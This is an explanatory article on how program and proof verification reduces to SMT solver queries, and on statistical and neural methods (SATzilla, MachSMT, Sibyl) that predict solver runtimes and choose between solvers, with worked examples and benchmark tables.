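# Predicting the cost of verifying machine-generated code and formal proofs

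## From program or proof to solver query

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Most automated tools split this work between a deductive verifier and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. A deductive verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or Why3, takes a program with logical annotations that state what the code should do, and translates both into formulas called proof obligations. The program is verified only when every obligation is valid, meaning true for all values of its variables. The verifier passes the obligations to the SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a formula over integers, arrays, bit-vectors and similar objects has a solution. Verifiers mainly use Z3 and cvc5.

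Many obligations take a solver a few milliseconds, but others run until they reach a time limit, and it is often hard to tell from the program text which will do so. Runtime prediction means trying to estimate how long a solver will take before it starts, and using the estimate to choose a solver, a time limit or an order of work. It matters more as language models write more code and formal proofs, because all of that output needs checking and machine time is limited.

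### One function and its obligations

Here is a function in Dafny's notation that returns the larger of two integers:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a && r >= b
  ensures r == a || r == b
{
  if a > b { r := a; } else { r := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which must hold whenever the function returns. Both lines are needed because a function that returned |a| + |b| would satisfy `r >= a && r >= b` without computing a maximum.

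To get from this text to formulas, verifiers commonly use Dijkstra's weakest-precondition calculus. The weakest precondition of some code for a postcondition Q is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees Q at the end. For an assignment `r := e`, the verifier computes it by replacing r with e throughout Q. An `if` needs one formula for each branch; lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the rule as forking the path into two children that continue independently. The full obligation, as Huang and Meyer (2022), in *A failed proof can yield a useful test*, write it, is that the function's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body. `Max` has no precondition, so what remains is one formula per branch:

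- if a > b, then a ≥ a and a ≥ b and (a = a or a = b)
- if a ≤ b, then b ≥ a and b ≥ b and (b = a or b = b)

SMT solvers search for solutions, so the verifier negates each obligation and asks whether the negation has one. In SMT-LIB, the common input language of these solvers, which puts operators before their arguments, the query for the branch a > b is:

```
(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const b Int)
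(assert (> a b))
(assert (not (and (>= a a) (>= a b)
                  (or (= a a) (= a b)))))
(check-sat)
```

A solution would be a pair of integers that makes the function take this branch and return a wrong result. No such pair exists, so the solver returns "unsat" and the obligation is valid.

Real queries are much bigger, partly because of loops. For each loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true through every iteration. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of integers. The function yields three obligations: the invariant holds on entry to the loop, each iteration preserves it, and on exit it implies the postcondition. The paper's simplified query for the preservation step fits on half a page, but the original is about 6,000 lines long because Verus begins it with a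 long prelude of axioms about vectors and other standard constructs. The number of obligations also grows quickly. In *Predicting SMT Solver Performance for Software Verification*, Healy, Monahan and Power (2017) counted 1,048 obligations, which Why3 calls goals, from the 128 example programs that ship with Why3. Queries also come from formal proofs. The proof assistant Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, includes a tool called Sledgehammer that lets users call SMT solvers.

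### Unsat, sat, unknown, timeout

Verification succeeds when the solver returns "unsat" for every obligation. If the solver and verifier have no bugs, the program then meets its specification, though the specification may not describe what its author wanted.

"Sat" means the solver found values that make the negated obligation true. Suppose someone writes `a < b` in `Max` by mistake. The query for the branch that returns `a` now has the solution `a = 0`, `b = 1`, and running `Max(0, 1)` does return 0. Huang and Meyer built Proof2Test, which turns such solutions into runnable tests for Eiffel programs. In one example, a function that finds the maximum of an array leaves its loop one step too early. The tool produced the array 0, 8 from the failed proof, and the function returned 0 on it, which made the cause plain.

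However, a sat answer does not necessarily mean that the code is wrong. Verifiers reason about a function call from the called function's contract and ignore its body, so a vague contract can admit values that no execution produces. Becker, Lourenço and Marché (2021), in *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking*, give a small example. A procedure `set_x(n)` stores n + 1 in a variable x, but its contract guarantees only x > n. A caller runs `set_x(2)` and asserts x = 3. The assertion holds in every execution, yet the solver returns sat with x = 4, which the contract allows. Tightening the contract fixes this. The same problem seems to have occurred in Huang and Meyer's bank-account example, where four failed proofs led to three failing tests and one that passed. The passing test was for a transfer routine that relies on a deposit routine, whose contract guarantees that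 the balance grows but not by how much.

"Unknown" means that the solver stopped without deciding, which is common when a formula has quantifiers ("for all x") or multiplies variables together. A timeout means that the solver reached its time limit, which doesn't show whether the code is right or wrong. A longer limit, another solver or one extra hint in the annotations might change the result to unsat, or the code might have a bug. These inconclusive answers are common in practice. When Healy and colleagues ran eight solvers on their 1,048 goals with a limit of 60 seconds, no solver refuted any goal, so every failed attempt ended in unknown, a timeout or an internal failure. Their programs were published examples and presumably mostly correct, so faulty code might well produce more refutations.

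### Why the cost varies so much

The simplest formulas are built only from true/false variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and deciding whether any of them satisfies it is NP-hard. No known method is fast on all such formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Formulas with quantifiers are harder still because they are undecidable in general, meaning no program can halt with the right answer on every one.

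These results concern the worst case and give almost no information about any particular formula. On 4,086 queries from Verus projects, Shah and colleagues found that their solver, Sundance, finished 75.4% within one second, 86.7% within ten and 90.2% within sixty. So sixty times the time limit bought about 15 percentage points. (Every query came from a project that its developers had already verified with Z3, so the set contains hardly any hopeless cases.)

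Whether and how quickly a solver settles a formula depends mostly on the path its search takes. Solvers like Sundance first treat each comparison, such as a > b, as a simple true/false value. A Boolean component picks the values, and specialised modules check whether they are consistent. If it has set both "a > b" and "not a ≥ b" to true, the arithmetic module reports a conflict and returns a clause that forbids the combination. The loop continues until a set of values passes every check or none is left. Heuristics decide which value to set next, and a good early choice can cut off most of the search. These heuristics are fragile, and renaming a variable can change the runtime drastically, which researchers call instability.

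Quantifiers bring in a further choice. A statement about all integers has infinitely many instances, and the solver has to pick the few that matter. Verifiers guide it with triggers, also known as patterns: a fact about every element `a[j]` might carry the trigger `a[j]`, so that the solver adds the instance for j = 5 once the term `a[5]` turns up in the search. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use three lines to show how this can go well or badly:

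```
forall x. f(x+1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

With the trigger f(x), the term f(0) prompts the instance x = 0. That instance contains f(1), which prompts x = 1, and so on. After x = 2, the solver has f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts the last line, so it returns unsat. Without the last line, there is no contradiction to find, and the chain of instances can go on forever, which is called a matching loop. Solvers therefore cap the depth of such chains, but too few instances lead to unknown and too many lead to a timeout. Cebeci and colleagues also describe a quantifier whose every instance creates two new matching terms. With a cap of c, it produces 2ᶜ⁻¹ instances, which is more than a million at c = 21. The Dafny documentation similarly warns programmers that verification fails without a key fact, and that with too many irrelevant facts in scope, the solver can follow fruitless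 chains of reasoning until it times out.

A solver can refute an invalid obligation with one counterexample, and checking it can be as easy as substituting a = 0 and b = 1 into the formula. To prove an obligation valid, the solver has to rule out every possible counterexample, and ruling out nearly all of them is not enough. A simple-looking formula may therefore take a long time to check because it is valid.

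The exclusion need not rest on trust, though, because some solvers can write out a proof along with an unsat answer, and a separate program can check it without repeating the search. Sundance writes a proof for every unsat answer. Its developers checked all the proofs from their evaluation, and every check succeeded except one, which timed out. Producing proofs can make other solvers much slower. On Dafny queries with a 60-second limit, Z3 solved 98.0% with proof production off and 66.5% with it on. According to Shah and colleagues, program verifiers do not check solver proofs, so in practice accepting an unsat answer usually means trusting the solver.

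### Scoring solvers and choices between them

Because solvers use different heuristics, one may fail on a formula that another solves immediately. A portfolio is a set of solvers, or of settings for one solver. A tool can select from the portfolio or run its members in sequence or in parallel. Selecting separately for each formula is called algorithm selection. PAR-2 is a common score for judging these choices, and it covers both speed and failure. It counts the runtime of each solved formula and twice the time limit for each unsolved one, so lower is better. In *Algorithm Selection for SMT*, Scott, Niemetz and colleagues add a penalty of ten times the limit for a wrong answer.

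Here is an invented example with three solvers, four formulas and a limit of 10 seconds, so that each timeout counts as 20:

| Formula | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 3 | timeout (20) | 1 |
| F2 | 2 | timeout (20) | 5 | 2 |
| F3 | timeout (20) | 4 | timeout (20) | 4 |
| F4 | 9 | timeout (20) | 1 | 1 |
| Total PAR-2 | 32 | 47 | 46 | 8 |

Solver A has the lowest total of the three, which makes it the single best solver, the one to use if a single solver must handle everything. The last column belongs to the virtual best solver, an imaginary selector that always picks the fastest solver for each formula and spends no time deciding. Any real selector has to beat 32 to be worth having and cannot do better than 8. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, measure how much of that gap a selector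 leaves open:

(selector's score − virtual best) / (single best − virtual best)

A value of 0 means perfect selection, and a value above 1 is worse than always running the single best solver. Suppose a selector chooses the fastest solver for F1, F2 and F3 but chooses A for F4. It scores 1 + 2 + 4 + 9 = 16 and leaves (16 − 8)/24, or a third, of the gap. If its only mistake is choosing B for F2, it scores 1 + 20 + 4 + 1 = 26 and leaves three quarters of the gap. Both selectors are right three times out of four, so accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a selector is.

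Another option is to run all three solvers in parallel and stop when the first finishes. The wait would be 8 seconds, the same as for the virtual best solver, but the three processors would use a total of 24 seconds of processor time, which matters when that is scarce.

How much selection could gain depends heavily on the formulas. On the Why3 goals of Healy and colleagues, with a limit of 10 seconds, the best single solver proved 632 of the 1,048 goals, whereas an ideal choice for each goal would have proved 837. Scott and colleagues compared solvers from the 2020 SMT competition. For quantified formulas over linear integer arithmetic, the single best solver's PAR-2 total was about 14 times that of the virtual best. For quantifier-free formulas that only bound differences between real variables, the two totals were within 1% of each other.

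Suppose that a coding model produces a large program and the verifier turns it into 10,000 obligations. Nine in ten finish within a second, and the rest reach a 60-second limit without a result. On one processor, the first 9,000 take at most two and a half hours, while the other 1,000 take almost 17 hours. Some of those 1,000 may be valid and need only a different solver; others may be false, in which case the code should go back to the model that wrote it. The practical question is how much of this can be predicted before running a solver, and whether the predictions are reliable enough to decide how to allocate machine time. The information available at that point includes the text of each formula, the program it came from, and records of how solvers performed on earlier formulas. An empirical hardness model is a statistical model fitted to such records that predicts runtime from measurable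 features of the formula.

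## Predicting a solver's runtime from counts of a formula's parts

Empirical hardness models became known through competitions for SAT solvers, which handle formulas built only from true/false variables. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe *SATzilla*, a selector that ran existing solvers and used one hardness model per solver to choose between them. It won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. MachSMT, a selector by Scott and colleagues, applies the same idea to SMT solvers, and its inputs are mostly counts of the symbols in a formula.

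### Fitting a model to past runs

To build a hardness model, a developer collects formulas similar to those the solver will later be used on, runs the solver on each and records the runtimes. The developer also computes each formula's features, which are numbers that describe it, such as its length. A regression then fits a function that predicts runtime from the features. With one such function f_s for each solver s, the developer can choose a solver for a new formula by computing its features x, evaluating every f_s(x), and running the solver with the lowest value.

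SATzilla's functions predict the logarithm of the runtime. On formulas of the same size, some runs take milliseconds and others take weeks, so a few long runs would outweigh all the others in a fit to raw seconds. On a log scale, predicting 10 seconds for a 1-second run is as large an error as predicting 1,000 seconds for a 100-second run.

The prediction is a weighted sum, w · φ(x). The vector φ(x) contains selected features and products of pairs of features, which let the effect of one feature depend on another. Ridge regression computes the weights directly:

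w = (ΦᵀΦ + δI)⁻¹ Φᵀy

Each row of Φ holds φ(x) for one formula, y holds the logarithms of the measured runtimes, and I is the identity matrix. The small constant δ (0.001 in SATzilla) keeps the weights from growing very large. Xu and colleagues had also tried more elaborate methods, including support vector machines and Gaussian processes, but these did not improve the predictions enough to justify the extra computation.

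The 2007 version of SATzilla used 48 features. Many describe the formula itself, such as the number of variables and the ratio of clauses to variables. Others come from probing, which means running a solver for about a second and recording how far it gets. Probing is slow, and computing the features typically took at least three seconds. On 19% of the industrial formulas, it reached the 60-second limit, and SATzilla then used a fixed solver instead. To avoid this delay on easy formulas, SATzilla first ran one or two solvers for a few seconds each. One of them solved 47.8% of the randomly generated formulas within five seconds.

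On a test set that mixed random, handmade and industrial formulas, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for the best single solver. On industrial formulas alone, its average time was about 23% lower than the best single solver's.

Hardness models for SAT are more accurate when fitted separately to satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Since a formula's satisfiability isn't known before it is solved, SATzilla uses a classifier to predict it from the formula's features and combines the two models' predictions accordingly. The classifier was correct for 94% of random, 92% of industrial and 70% of handmade formulas. In verification, satisfiable formulas correspond to invalid obligations and unsatisfiable formulas to valid ones.

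### Runs that reach the time limit

Developers set a time limit on each training run, so they know only that the slowest runs would have taken longer. Statisticians call such data censored. The same problem arises when estimating lifespans from data that includes people who are still alive.

Leaving these runs out, or recording the limit as their runtime, makes the predictions too low. In an invented example, ten formulas have identical features. Five take 10 seconds, the other five would take 10,000 seconds, and the limit is 1,000 seconds. The regression has to predict the same value for all ten, which is the mean of their log runtimes. In base 10, the true mean is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, or about 316 seconds. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives a mean of 1, or 10 seconds. Recording the limit gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2, or 100 seconds. The error tends to be worst for solvers that often time out, so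 the selector would choose them too often.

SATzilla uses a method that Schmee and Hahn published in 1979. It starts from the model that takes the limit as the runtime, and it treats the log runtimes as normally distributed around the model's prediction. For each unfinished run, it then replaces the limit with the mean of the part of the distribution that lies above the limit, refits the model, and repeats both steps until the predictions settle. For a prediction μ, a standard deviation σ and a log limit c, the replacement is

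μ + σ · h((c − μ)/σ)

where h(z) is the normal density at z divided by the probability of exceeding z. In the example, μ = 2, σ = 1 and c = 3. Since h(1) is about 1.53, the unfinished runs move from 3 to 3.53, or roughly 3,350 seconds, and the prediction rises from 100 seconds to 183. If σ stays at 1, further rounds bring it to about 197. That is still below 316, because a normal curve puts most of the unseen runs only a little above the limit, but it is much closer than 10 or 100. In earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues, both of the simple treatments did significantly worse than this method.

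*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) adapts the method to random forests, which average many decision trees. *Run2Survive* (2020) instead predicts the probability that a solver is still running at each moment. Xu and colleagues later avoided having to estimate runtimes for unfinished runs by predicting a solver's competition score, which is zero for an unfinished run.

None of this helps with formulas that the developer removes. Xu and colleagues collected 4,811 formulas and dropped the roughly 32% that none of their seven solvers finished within 1,200 seconds. Dropping them matters little for choosing among those solvers, since every choice would have failed, but it removes the slowest cases, which matter for estimating how much machine time a batch of obligations will need.

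### How MachSMT turns a formula into a prediction

MachSMT computes 196 features from the text of a formula. Of these, 184 count how often a particular keyword or operator occurs, such as `assert`, `forall` or bit-vector addition. The other twelve include the average nesting depth of quantifiers, the average length of chains of array updates, and the size of the file in bytes. MachSMT does no probing. By default it stops computing features after ten seconds and records −1 for any that are missing.

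For the `Max` query shown earlier, the features include two assertions, two declared constants, two uses each of `>=` and `=`, one each of `>`, `not`, `and` and `or`, and a size of about 150 bytes. Almost all the others are zero. If the programmer makes the mistake described earlier and writes `a < b`, and the verifier expresses the new condition as `(> b a)`, all 196 features stay the same, but the answer changes from unsat to sat. Both queries are trivial, but in a large formula, a change that leaves the counts the same could also change the runtime a great deal. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) similarly criticises handmade features in a neighbouring field for compressing complex structures into flat summary statistics and often failing to carry over from one problem domain to another.

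MachSMT next rescales each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training formulas. It then multiplies the 196 features in pairs, which gives 38,416 products per formula, although only 19,306 are distinct because the order of the factors doesn't matter. Many of the training sets contain only a few hundred formulas, so a regression with this many inputs can easily find products that match the runtimes by chance.

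MachSMT therefore uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the products to 35 numbers. PCA finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. SATzilla instead picks individual features through repeated trial fits. That would take too long for MachSMT, which can involve more than a thousand models. However, PCA doesn't use the runtimes, so it may discard a property that varies little between formulas but strongly affects a solver's runtime.

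The final step is AdaBoost regression with 200 decision trees. Each tree predicts a runtime through a series of yes/no tests on the 35 numbers. AdaBoost fits the trees one after another, each time giving more weight to formulas that the earlier trees predicted badly, and then combines their predictions. For an unfinished run, the training value is the PAR-2 score, which is twice the time limit, regardless of how much longer the solver would have needed.

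MachSMT fits a separate model for each solver in each logic. In SMT-LIB, a logic specifies what a formula may contain. For example, QF_BV covers quantifier-free formulas over bit-vectors, while UFNIA allows quantifiers, non-linear integer arithmetic and uninterpreted functions (functions with no built-in meaning). Solvers often use different algorithms for different logics, so runs from one logic could distort the predictions for another.

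MachSMT can also compare solvers two at a time without predicting runtimes. For each pair, a classifier predicts which solver will be faster on the formula, and MachSMT chooses the solver that the fewest others are predicted to beat. Ten solvers need 45 of these classifiers, but only ten runtime models. In the competition tests, the runtime models improved on the classifiers' PAR-2 scores by a median of 59.8%. One likely reason is that classification treats all mistakes alike, however much time they waste. Xu and colleagues raise this objection to classification in general.

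### Results on competition data

The annual SMT competition, SMT-COMP, had one division per logic at the time. Scott and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on its recorded runs from 2019 and 2020. They split each division's formulas randomly into five parts, fitted the models on four, chose solvers for the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every formula once.

MachSMT's runtime models beat the single best solver in 57 of 119 divisions. In six of the 56 single-query divisions in 2020, no improvement was possible because the single best solver's PAR-2 total already equalled the virtual best solver's. The following table gives PAR-2 totals for some of those 56 divisions. The last column is the share of the gap between the single best and virtual best solver that MachSMT did not close.

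| Division (formulas) | Single best | MachSMT | Virtual best | Gap left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF_BVFPLRA (153) | 31,111.1 | 174.7 | 159.5 | 0.0005 |
| QF_LIA (2,508) | 579,953.4 | 269,473.4 | 169,595.8 | 0.24 |
| QF_BV (6,861) | 431,768.2 | 400,073.9 | 244,154.8 | 0.83 |
| UFNIA (5,041) | 913,033.2 | 861,190.5 | 603,779.5 | 0.83 |
| UFLIA (2,278) | 2,363,827.7 | 2,439,073.8 | 2,139,934.2 | 1.34 |
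| UFDTLIA (277) | 250,883.7 | 355,323.4 | 207,326.4 | 3.40 |
| QF_AUFLIA (467) | 18.3 | 2,412.6 | 9.1 | 261 |

The top row is the best result in the test, a reduction of 99.4%. In the bottom row, MachSMT's score is about 130 times worse than the single best solver's. Both results depend on very few formulas. The time limit in 2020 was 1,200 seconds, and each unsolved formula added 2,400 to the score. If MachSMT failed on exactly one QF_AUFLIA formula, the other 466 took 12.6 seconds in total, less than the best solver's 18.3. So it probably chose well on almost every formula and made one mistake that accounts for nearly all of its score. In QF_BVFPLRA, the best single solver missed at most twelve formulas, and MachSMT solved them all.

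In normal use, MachSMT would probably have avoided the QF_AUFLIA loss. It first tests its models by cross-validation, and if always running the best solver does better in a logic, it uses that solver instead.

The three rows that begin with UF are the most relevant to program verification, because deductive verifiers rely heavily on quantifiers and uninterpreted functions. MachSMT gained 5.7% in one of these divisions and lost 3.2% and 41.6% in the other two, much weaker results than the headline figure.

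Older figures for the tool are not comparable with newer ones. In *MachSMT*, Scott, Niemetz and colleagues (2021) reported that an earlier version with 162 features won in 54 divisions, with improvements of up to 198.4%. A positive score can't fall by more than 100%, so they must have calculated the percentage differently.

The random split also makes the test fairly lenient, since formulas from one application can end up in both the training and test sets. Scott and colleagues warn that MachSMT may do worse on new kinds of formulas and strongly encourage users to add runtimes for their own formulas and rebuild the models.

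### When file size misleads, and what domain knowledge adds

MachSMT chose poorly for some formulas in a family of small QF_BV benchmarks because it relied on file size. The benchmarks test whether a solver can recognise that two bit-vector expressions are equivalent, which is trivial if the solver has the right rewriting rule built in. MachSMT picked Bitwuzla, which won the division and is usually the fastest solver on small files. However, Bitwuzla lacks some of the rules, and other solvers did better on some of the formulas. File size was a good guide on the rest of the data, but the difficulty of these formulas depended on which rules a solver had.

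Features that come from the application can help. Scott and colleagues tested this on firewall and router queries from SecGuru, a network verification tool by Microsoft Research. They used separate sets of 5,000 queries for training and testing, and MachSMT chose among Bitwuzla, cvc5 and Z3. With the standard features, MachSMT's PAR-2 score was 42.5% better than that of Bitwuzla, the best single solver. They then added a few facts about each query, such as whether it concerned a firewall or a router, how many rules allowed or denied traffic, and how wide the ranges of addresses and ports were. This raised the improvement over Bitwuzla to 77.3%, which means the added facts cut MachSMT's own score by about 60%.

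This experiment used ridge regression, whose weights show which features mattered. The weights were much larger for the added features, in particular the number of rules that allow traffic. The training and test queries all came from one tool, so the result probably applies more to a selector for a single project than to one for general use. A deductive verifier can supply similar information, such as whether an obligation concerns a loop invariant or a postcondition. A general SMT selector that counts symbols does not use this information directly.

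### Predicted order and predicted time

Scott and colleagues call the accuracy of their runtime predictions "quite poor". Solver selection can still work because it only requires ranking the solvers correctly. If the predictions for three solvers are all ten times too high, the solver with the lowest prediction is still the fastest. But estimating whether 10,000 obligations will take three hours or thirty requires accurate runtimes.

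The same weakness affects MachSMT's rule for dividing time between solvers. Besides giving all the time to the top choice, MachSMT can suggest a share for each solver, using a function called softmin. For predicted runtimes x₁ to xₙ, solver i receives

e^(−xᵢ) / (e^(−x₁) + … + e^(−xₙ))

Suppose the predictions for solvers A, B and C are 2, 3 and 5 seconds. The shares depend on the unit in which the tool expresses these times:

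| Unit | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds (2,000; 3,000; 5,000) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Seconds (2; 3; 5) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Minutes (0.033; 0.05; 0.083) | 34.1% | 33.5% | 32.4% |

Softmin sets each solver's share from the differences between predictions, so changing the unit of time scales those differences and changes the shares. If two solvers had predicted runtimes of 100 and 110 seconds and 1,200 seconds to divide between them, the second would get about 0.05 seconds, even though the difference between the predictions is negligible given their inaccuracy. An error that multiplies every prediction by the same factor likewise changes the shares without changing the solvers' order.

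Applying softmin to the natural logarithms of the predicted runtimes would make each solver's share independent of the unit of time. Since e^(−ln x) = 1/x, the share would be proportional to 1 divided by the solver's predicted runtime. In the example, the shares would be 48%, 32% and 19% whatever the unit.

The sample output that Scott and colleagues print doesn't show which unit they meant. It gives Bitwuzla 81.102%, CVC4 16.180% and Z3 2.718%, but these figures are probably made up, because the last two have the digits of the golden ratio and e. Scott and colleagues also compared the two ways of allocating time, using settings of the solver cvc5. Softmin solved 116 more of the 65,932 formulas than giving all the time to the top choice.

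### Later comparisons

In *Learning Unified Graph and Language Representations for SMT Algorithm Selection*, Lu, Sarnighausen-Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested MachSMT on data from SMT-COMP 2024. They chose nine logics in which the virtual best solver solved at least 50 more formulas than the competition winner, so better solver selection could make a large difference. They trained on 75% of the formulas, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

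MachSMT improved on the winner's PAR-2 score in eight of the nine logics, but usually not by much. It closed 84.7% of the gap between the winner and the virtual best solver in QF_LIA, but the median was 17%. In UFNIA, its score was worse than the winner's by 129% of that gap, and it solved about 23 fewer formulas per test set.

Symbol counts only partly explain these weak results. Lu and colleagues built a simple selector, SMT-Select-Lite, whose 215 features are again almost all counts. It uses pairwise classifiers, but weights each training formula by the difference between the two solvers' PAR-2 scores. If one solver takes a second and the other times out at 1,200 seconds, the formula has a weight of 2,399. If they take 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, the weight is 0.2. This selector beat MachSMT in all nine logics and closed a median of 55% of the gap, with an average overhead of less than 0.1 seconds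 per formula. In UFNIA, the only one of the nine logics with uninterpreted functions, it closed just 15%.

Lu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the weighting. In their tests, MachSMT's unweighted comparators did worse than its runtime models, so comparing solvers in pairs is evidently not enough. But SMT-Select-Lite also uses a different type of classifier and omits PCA, and their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the weighting.

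Some tools also use counts to schedule several solvers, which they run one after another on the same formula. *SMTgazer*, a 2025 scheduler that Lu and colleagues say uses MachSMT's features, achieved a PAR-2 score 44.65% lower than that of Sibyl, a neural selector, on six sets of formulas from real applications. But Sibyl picks only one solver per formula, so some of that advantage may come from SMTgazer's ability to try another.

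## Selecting solvers with neural networks that read the whole formula

Symbol counts ignore how the symbols in a formula connect, which is why the mistake in `Max` left them unchanged. They are also the same for these two formulas over integers:

- Formula 1: x < y, y < x, z < w
- Formula 2: x < y, y < z, z < w

Both formulas have four variables, three assertions and three uses of `<`, and their files have the same length, so MachSMT computes identical features for them. However, Formula 1 has no solution, because x can't be both smaller and larger than y, while the values 1, 2, 3, 4 solve Formula 2.

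Graph neural networks take these connections as input. *Graph Neural Networks for Scheduling of SMT Solvers* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2021) was the first paper to use one to choose between SMT solvers.

### Passing messages through a formula

Hůla and colleagues turn every operator, variable and number in a formula into a node, and draw an edge from each operator to its arguments. Each variable has one node however often it occurs, so assertions that share a variable are connected through it. They also add the reverse of every edge so that information can travel both ways.

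Each node starts with a vector that encodes its type, such as "variable" or "multiplication". In each round, the network combines each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors and transforms the result with learned weights. After k rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within k edges of it. The network then merges all the node vectors into one and uses it to predict each solver's runtime.

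The two formulas above show how this works if each vector is a single number. Every node starts at 1, and in each round it adds its neighbours' numbers to its own:

| | Formula 1: comparisons | Formula 1: x, y, z, w | Formula 2: comparisons | Formula 2: x, y, z, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Round 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
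| Round 2 | 9, 9, 7 | 9, 9, 5, 5 | 8, 9, 8 | 5, 9, 9, 5 |

After the second round, the comparison z < w in Formula 1 has the value 7 because neither z nor w appears in any other assertion. No node in Formula 2 has this value, but the average over all seven nodes is still the same for both formulas. Real networks therefore also apply a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the network subtracts 8 from every value and then applies this function, the averages become 4/7 and 3/7. Training adjusts the weights until such differences help predict runtimes.

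The graph still leaves out some information. The update rule treats all of a node's neighbours alike, so the network can't distinguish x < y from y < x and would miss the mistake in `Max` from earlier. The graph also omits the values of numbers. Hůla and colleagues give the example "a ≥ 3 and not 2a ≥ 3", which has no solution. Replacing 2 with 0.5 makes a = 3 a solution but doesn't change the graph.

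The order of the assertions is also missing, and it can affect the runtime even though it can't affect the answer. For *GraSS*, a selector for SAT solvers, Zhang, Ghose and colleagues (2024) shuffled the clauses of thirty formulas twenty times each and found that the runtime of the solver Kissat sometimes varied widely. They therefore added each clause's position to its node.

### How Sibyl ranks solvers

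*Sibyl* (Leeson, Dwyer and Filieri, 2023) uses a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node's message. It scores each solver and selects the one with the highest score, without predicting runtimes. Leeson and Dwyer (2022) had built a similar network that reads whole programs and ranks verifiers.

For training, it compares the solvers in pairs. If solver i was faster than solver j on a formula, and their scores are gᵢ and gⱼ, the penalty is

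max(0, m − (gᵢ − gⱼ))

The penalty is zero once the faster solver leads by at least the margin m, which depends on how far apart the two solvers rank on that formula. Suppose solver A takes 1 second, B takes 2, and C times out at 1,200. A and B have the same margin as B and C, because each pair is one rank apart. But choosing B over A adds only 1 to the PAR-2 score, while choosing C over B adds 2,398. Lu and colleagues suggest this is one reason their graph network, which weights each pair by the PAR-2 difference, did better than Sibyl.

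### Sibyl in four settings

Leeson and colleagues tested Sibyl on formulas from the SMT competition and from three kinds of software tool. The first, a symbolic execution engine, runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs and uses a solver to find which paths are possible. The second, a bounded model checker, searches for errors up to a fixed number of steps. The third, a program synthesiser, generates candidate programs and checks them with a solver. They report that Sibyl improved on the state of the art in nearly every case.

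A later paper, *SMTgazer*, compares Sibyl and MachSMT directly, reusing Sibyl's recorded runtimes and retraining both selectors with ten random seeds. The tool queries came from running the engine KLEE on 25 programs, the model checker ESBMC on 11,369 C files, and the synthesiser DryadSynth on competition problems. The table shows average PAR-2 scores in seconds, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. The fixed solver is the one with the lowest total time on the training data.

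| Test set (formulas) | Fixed solver | MachSMT | Sibyl | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, QF_BV (1,737) | 41.16 | 50.64 | 49.66 | 9.63 |
| Competition, QF_NIA (1,767) | 274.49 | 369.91 | 257.33 | 18.57 |
| Competition, ELA (2,495) | 28.03 | 26.87 | 1,539.63 | 0.70 |
| Model checking (65,003) | 2.18 | 2.79 | 1.68 | 0.58 |
| Symbolic execution (73,391) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
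| Synthesis (79,981) | 1.60 | 0.080 | 2.13 | 0.019 |

(QF_NIA is non-linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers, and ELA combines uninterpreted functions with linear arithmetic.)

Sibyl beat MachSMT on four of the six sets and the fixed solver on three. It did best on symbolic execution and model checking, where its score was about 33% and 23% lower than the fixed solver's. On synthesis, it left an average of 70 of almost 80,000 queries unsolved, and these account for nearly all of its score.

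On ELA, Sibyl failed on 1,598 of the 2,495 formulas, while the fixed solver, cvc5, failed on 26. Poor ranking alone seems unlikely to explain so many failures, and part of the cause may be PySMT, the library that Sibyl uses to read formulas. In a different logic, UFNIA, Lu and colleagues found that PySMT couldn't build a graph for 83.8% of the formulas, mainly because it lacks operators such as integer division.

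Leeson and colleagues also say that Sibyl generalises better than earlier selectors. The results on the tool queries partly support this, since Sibyl beat MachSMT on two of the three sets even though the selectors trained on only a fifth of the data. But the training and test queries in each set came from the same tool, so these results give little evidence of how well Sibyl would handle queries from a new one. When Lu and colleagues tested both selectors on seven competition logics, Sibyl beat MachSMT in only two, and in three it did worse than always running the competition winner.

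### Giving a second solver a chance

Sibyl commits to one solver, so a wrong choice can use up the whole time limit. Hůla and colleagues tested how much this matters. On 2,654 formulas about non-linear real arithmetic, the best single solver solved 2,120. Choosing one solver per formula raised this to 2,343 with a model based on symbol counts and to 2,403 with the graph network. But running all nine solvers in random order, with a ninth of the time each, solved 2,494. The graph network improved on the counts by 60 formulas, and the random schedule improved on the graph network by another 91. (The counts model had only 12 to 20 features, so it was weaker than MachSMT.)

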